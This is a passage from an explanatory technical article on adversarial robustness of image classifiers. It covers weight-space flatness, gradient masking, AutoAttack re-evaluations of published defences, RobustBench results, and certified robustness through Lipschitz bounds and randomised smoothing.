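In ordinary training, the effect is small. The five networks' values were 10% to 12% too high at the start of training, and weight decay then reduced the excess. But setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles $\kappa$ on average. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity.

Opazo also repaired the guarantee. For a change $u$ to the features $h$,

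$$\ell(h+u)-\ell(h) \;\le\; \|\nabla_h \ell\|_2\,\|u\|_2 + \tfrac18 D^2\|u\|_2^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two rows of $w$. Dividing the resulting radius by the extractor's Lipschitz constant gives a radius for the image, if someone can establish that constant. The repaired bound no longer uses weight-space flatness at all. It uses the slope of the loss and a limit on its curvature, both with respect to the features.

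The ambiguity is a bigger problem when $\kappa$ is part of the training objective, as in a 2025 study of whether flatness causes networks to generalise. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions and shifted the rows of one network in each pair until $\kappa$ was 100 times as large. After one training step, the predictions differed in every pair. In the five pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained end to end, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. When the rows were centred, the predictions in each pair stayed identical up to rounding error. The shifts were deliberately extreme, and Opazo did not test whether the change affects adversarial robustness.

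AWP and the measure of Stutz and colleagues have a milder version of the same weakness. Both limit weight changes relative to each layer's size, which removes the effect of rescaling a layer. But adding the same vector to every row of the last layer makes that layer larger and so allows larger weight changes. Opazo's figures suggest that this rarely matters in ordinary networks, and centring the rows would prevent the problem.

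### What weight flatness can stand in for

Weight-space flatness is most useful as a warning of overfitting during adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues found that flatness on the training images was also a good indicator of robustness on test images, so one can monitor it without using test data. AWP is the best-supported way to increase flatness, because its robustness gains hold under AutoAttack and it adds little training time.

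Flatness in the weights is a poor substitute for a robustness test. The flatness measure that correlates with robustness requires attacking the images again for each of ten perturbed copies of the network, whereas attacking the original network once gives its robust accuracy directly. Flatness of the ordinary loss can be measured without attacks, but that loss may be flat only because the network is confident. Weight-space flatness alone also cannot certify robustness, because a certificate requires a bound on how the loss or the logits respond to the input.

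## How do we know that the robustness is real?

An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested 49 published networks with AutoAttack. CURE and TRADES lost about three percentage points of robust accuracy and LLR lost none, but a few related defences lost nearly all of theirs. Only a certificate can rule out better attacks, and none of these penalties provides one.

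### How adversarial examples escape gradient attacks

A two-class linear classifier can show gradient masking. Let the score be $s = w \cdot x$ with $\|w\|_1 = 100$, and take a correctly classified image with a score of 2. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 can lower the score by $100 \times 8/255 \approx 3.1$, so the image has an adversarial example. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes no decisions, so every adversarial example remains. But the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss has an L1 norm of $\|w\|_1/(1+e^{s})$, which shrinks very fast as the constant grows.

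| Scale | Score at the image | Norm of the loss gradient | Score after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000002 | −11 |
| 100 | 200 | about $10^{-83}$ | −114 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they still work at a scale of 10. At a scale of 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The attacks then leave the image unchanged, and it counts as robust.

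Scaling up the classifier's scores lowers both the loss-gradient penalty and the ordinary loss at every image the classifier gets right. It raises both at images the classifier gets wrong. For example, at an image with a score of −2, scaling by 10 raises the gradient norm from 88 to 1,000. Mistakes therefore limit the scaling during training, but a large network may make none on its training images.

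The same thing happens in ordinary networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. Ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 0.25%, and AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The average gradient norm was 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded and 0.03 on those where it failed.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was exactly zero, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced the defence's accuracy only to 79.67%. Just dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

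Gradients can also be large but misleading, as in catastrophic overfitting.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known smoothness penalty to fail a stronger test. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018. It penalises the distance between a network's logits for an image and for an adversarial version of that image. On ImageNet, at a radius of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD, up from a previous best of 1.5%.

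A few months after adversarial logit pairing was proposed, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for many more steps and reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6%. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that the surface was often bumpy. The penalty compares the network's outputs on the image and on whatever point the training attack finds, so a network can satisfy it by making that attack fail. TRADES has a very similar penalty and has held up much better, so one can't tell from the formula alone whether a method will mask its gradients.

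### Checks that expose masking

Several simple checks can reveal the problem.

1. Run the attack with more steps and more random starts. Accuracy should soon stop falling.
2. Compare attacks with and without gradients. If the gradient-free attack does more damage, the gradients are probably misleading.
3. Try adversarial examples made for another network. They should do less damage than a direct attack.
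4. Increase the radius. Accuracy should eventually fall to zero.
5. Attack the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, which removes the effect of high confidence.

These checks can show that a test was too weak, but passing all of them doesn't prove that a network is robust.

AutoAttack combines four attacks into one fixed procedure with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

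- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, attacks the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
- A second run of APGD aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 evaluations of the network and no gradients.

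APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius. At set iterations, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio. Its untargeted form is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 20, 12 and 4, with the first class correct, it equals $-8/16 = -0.5$. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives the same value, so a network can't weaken this attack by becoming more confident.

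The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On the networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss. APGD left 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with the ratio loss.

Using several attacks matters because each can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted version. Against another defence, FAB did not fool the network on any image, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight.

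### How the penalties held up

The table compares the original claims with Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The radius is 8/255, except for TRADES, which uses the almost identical 0.031.

| Method | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| CURE, smaller network | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| CURE, larger network | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
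| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| Robust self-training | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 86.46 | 56.30 | 56.03 |

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of every one of the 49 networks except LLR. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* had already tested LLR with an attack that targeted every wrong class, and Croce and Hein note that this attack used 200 steps and 180 restarts, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. Uesato and colleagues also targeted every wrong class, and their accuracy fell by only 0.27 points. The other methods in the table lost about three points each.

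Those drops in accuracy don't look like a sign of gradient masking. Against the larger CURE network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 41.72%, close to the original claim, and the targeted version of APGD accounts for the whole drop to 38.50%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 47.69%, so the gradient-based attacks still did more damage. The first tests were somewhat too weak, but most of the reported robustness was real. The retest did shrink TRADES's lead over LLR from 3.6 points to 0.2.

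For GradAlign, the leaderboard RobustBench gives 43.93%, close to the 44.54% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured with AutoAttack themselves.

Two other defences with familiar-sounding names did much worse. Jacobian adversarially regularised networks train the Jacobian to resemble a natural image rather than penalising its size. Their robust accuracy fell from a reported 15.5% to 0.26%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 35% on ImageNet by aligning gradients with image edges, so the way a network's gradients come to look like images evidently matters a great deal. The other defence, a 2020 method called manifold regularisation for adversarial robustness, has 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

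The gradient penalty on ImageNet has no such history, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack from the start. The catalogue of downloadable models in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the gradient-penalty network at 51.56% robust accuracy at 4/255, practically the same as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported. A larger Swin transformer with the same penalty reaches 79.36% clean and 53.82% robust accuracy. Adversarially trained Swin transformers of the same two sizes reach 56.16% and 59.56% robust accuracy, so the larger network does not narrow the gap.

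There appear to be no published AutoAttack results for LFR, VAT, TNAR, Jakubovitz and Giryes's Jacobian penalty, Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty, or LLR's ImageNet network. The 47.0% robust accuracy reported for LLR's network comes from an untargeted attack. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at 4/255 from 33.38% to 27.6%, so LLR's figure could also be several points too high.

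### How far they are from the best networks

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from 2024, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter 21 points above LLR. It is a very large network trained on 300 million generated images in addition to the original data. The best entry without collected or generated extra images, also from 2024, reaches 58.09% robust accuracy, only about five points above LLR and TRADES. Most of the 21-point gap therefore probably comes from data and network size, so the gap is little evidence about the penalties.

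On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy in the catalogue is 59.68%, achieved by a large Swin transformer in a paper first posted in December 2023. A network of the same size trained with the gradient penalty scores about six points lower, but has slightly higher clean accuracy.

### What AutoAttack can miss

Researchers can also design an adaptive attack, which targets one particular defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated this by searching through combinations of reusable attack components. Their method outperformed AutoAttack in tests on 24 defences.

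Croce and colleagues restrict which networks can enter RobustBench. A network must have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and classify without running an optimisation procedure. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. For each network, the leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

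Even with these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. On one network, its gradient-free attack, Square Attack, lowered robust accuracy by over 10 points more than all its gradient attacks combined, which is a warning sign. This network had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced that to 7.40%. Another network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when researchers added adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

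The problem affects the top of the rankings. Bunzel's best CIFAR-10 result, 75.28%, comes from a network with an added module called MeanSparse. An adaptive attack lowers it to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the plain network it was built from. On ImageNet, Bunzel's best figure is 62.12%, while the catalogue gives 58.92% for what appears to be the same network.

Passing a strong test is also little evidence of robustness to changes outside the perturbation ball. In a small demonstration with heavy artificial fog on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the robust self-training network got 31.1% right and an ordinary network got 74.4%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but fog is a clear exception.

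### From a penalty to a guarantee

A smoothness penalty lowers a network's average sensitivity at the points evaluated during training, but a guarantee has to cover every point in the ball around a particular test image. That requires an upper bound on how fast the logits can change.

Suppose the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the L2 norm. A change $\delta$ to the input then moves this vector by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, and so changes the gap between any two logits by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. If the margin at $x$ is $m$, the answer cannot change as long as

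$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The first-order estimate of Jakubovitz and Giryes has the same form, but here $L$ has to hold throughout the region.

If a network has $L = 1$ and an image's two largest logits are 1.9 for the correct class and 1.1 for the next, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.57, which covers the usual L2 attack radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An image with a margin of 0.6 has a certified radius of only 0.42. It may have no adversarial example within 0.5, but the bound doesn't rule one out.

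Computing the Lipschitz constant $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, which gives an easy upper bound. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of $2^{20}$, or about a million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

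Penalising steepness at sampled points does not guarantee robustness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves a version of the radius formula for a network followed by a simple classifier, but its penalty checks only sampled neighbours of each image. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.2, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. But some pairs of points still violate the steepness limit, so the robustness is empirical and not certified.

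An attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound, so together they can determine it closely. For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%. For a CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the corresponding figures at 8/255 are 32.24% and 32.64%. We therefore know the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

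### Certificates by design

Some networks limit the Lipschitz constant through their construction. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certificate needs only the margin from one forward pass. An orthogonal matrix has this property because it preserves the distance between any two inputs, and the ReLU never increases distances. Training can't adjust the entries of an orthogonal matrix freely, but it can adjust an unconstrained square matrix $A$ and convert it. With $B = A - A^\top$, the Cayley transform

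$$W = \big(I + \tfrac12 B\big)\big(I - \tfrac12 B\big)^{-1}$$

is always orthogonal. This keeps the bound from exploding with depth, but it also restricts what the network can learn. It has to produce large margins without ever stretching the distance between two images.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier and does not need its Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability $p > \tfrac12$ under the noise, no change to the image shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in the L2 norm can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. The radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, since $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes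 by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Because $p$ has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and one certificate can take many thousands of forward passes.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet in 2019 at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. These figures are not comparable with the ImageNet results under AutoAttack. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of only $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.33/255$, about a twelfth of the usual 4/255.
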